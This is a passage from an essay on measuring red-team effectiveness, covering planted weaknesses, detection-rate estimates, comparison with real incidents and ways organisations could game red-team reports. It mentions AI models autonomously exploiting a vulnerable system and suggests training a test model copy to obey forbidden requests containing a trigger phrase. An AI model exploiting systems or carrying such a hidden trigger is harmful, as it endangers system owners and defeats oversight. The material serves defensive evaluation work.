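If a team finds 12 of 20 planted weaknesses, its detection rate is 60 per cent, with a plausible range of about 39 to 78 per cent. If it also finds 30 real flaws in the same search, the system probably had about 50 (30/0.6), of which about 20 remain.

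That last step works only if the planted weaknesses are as hard to find as the real ones. They may well be easier, because people tend to plant flaws they already know about. If the 30 real flaws the team found are only 30 per cent of the total, the system has 100 flaws and 70 remain. One remedy is to plant flaws copied from real incidents at other organisations, including some that went unnoticed for a long time.

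Automated attackers can repeat the same test many times. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs of AI models attacking a system with known flaws. The most reliable model, Gemini Flash-Lite, fully exploited the system in 85 per cent of its runs. The researchers' first draft confused failures by a model with failures by its provider, such as overloaded servers, and they had to reclassify the results. Anyone testing people should also record why each attempt failed, since a team that ran out of time before reaching a planted flaw needs different help from one that looked at it and missed it.

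Planted weaknesses can also be dangerous because a real attacker may find one first. They belong in a copy of the system or behind close monitoring, and somebody has to remove them afterwards. With AI models, a developer could train a test copy to obey forbidden requests that contain a certain phrase, then ask the red team to find the flaw.

### Comparing findings with real incidents

After each real attack, an organisation can check whether its red team had already reported the weakness, had tested that route without finding the weakness, or had never tested the route. Suppose that, out of ten incidents, the team had reported the weakness in four, missed it in three and never tested the route in three. The organisation then has four slow repairs, three failures of skill or effort, and three gaps in coverage, like the one that Anthropic's 2026 incidents revealed.

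A shared catalogue of attack techniques makes the comparison easier. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The Center matched the behaviour it found to ATLAS techniques and identified the ones that attackers rely on most. MITRE's October 2026 update to ATT&CK added attacks on American water utilities. A water company could look up the techniques used in those attacks and check whether its red team had tried them beforehand.

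Incidents are a poor way to rank teams, though. Suppose an excellent team finds 90 of 100 flaws and the company repairs all 90. Every later break-in must use one of the other ten, so the team will have predicted none of them. A much worse team that finds ten of the 100 flaws, at a company that repairs nothing, will have predicted about a tenth of the break-ins. To rank teams more fairly, a company should also count real attacks that failed because of its repairs, and it could look at incidents in similar organisations that hadn't made those repairs.

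Most organisations also have too few serious incidents to calculate a reliable percentage, and they don't notice all of the ones they have. A year without detected incidents could mean that the defences are good, that nobody tried, or that an intruder is still inside.

### A minimum report

Feffer and Sinha found in 2024 that there was no common way to report AI red-teaming results, and that companies were often vague about what they did afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change which risks a test covers. A red-teaming report that leaves these out is very hard to interpret.

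The measures above could make up a minimum report, but an organisation under pressure could game every one of them.

| What to report | How someone could game it | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Threat list, its date, its weights and who set them | Leave out the attacks most likely to succeed | Outsiders set the list before testing begins |
| Coverage by count, by weight, and after adjusting for fidelity | Try each technique once, in the easiest way, and score it generously | Outside analysts score a random sample from the logs |
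| Age of the results and the discount applied | Repeat only the old tests that are sure to give the same result | Somebody outside the team draws the sample |
| Team members, hours, instructions, access and tools | Count idle time as testing | Check the hours against activity logs |
| Overlap between two teams and the estimated total | Let the teams compare notes, which lowers the estimate | Keep them apart until both have reported |
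| Share of successes that are the only one of their type | Submit many small variations of known attacks | Fix the types in advance and count variations once |
| Share of planted weaknesses found | Plant easy ones or leak their locations | An outsider chooses and hides them |
| Comparison with later incidents | Issue vague warnings that would fit almost anything | Count only dated reports that name the system and the technique |

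The Good-Turing estimate is probably the easiest to game. If the team with 14 one-off types among 200 successes submits another 800 slight variations of attacks it already has, the estimate drops from 7 to 1.4 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything new.

The hours spent attacking a safeguard should be measured more carefully than they usually are, because any claim about how long experts need to defeat it depends on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the total time participants spent attacking an AI system from their activity on it and a survey. The researchers warned that people may have overstated their hours in the survey. An overstated total makes a safeguard look stronger than it is, so a developer has little reason to correct it.

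A small organisation can't do all of this every year, but it could start with a dated threat list, the three coverage percentages and ten or twenty planted weaknesses. These would reveal far more than most red-team reports do. An organisation that has a standing team and also hires outsiders once a year can add the overlap estimate for little more than the cost of keeping an unrepaired copy of its system.
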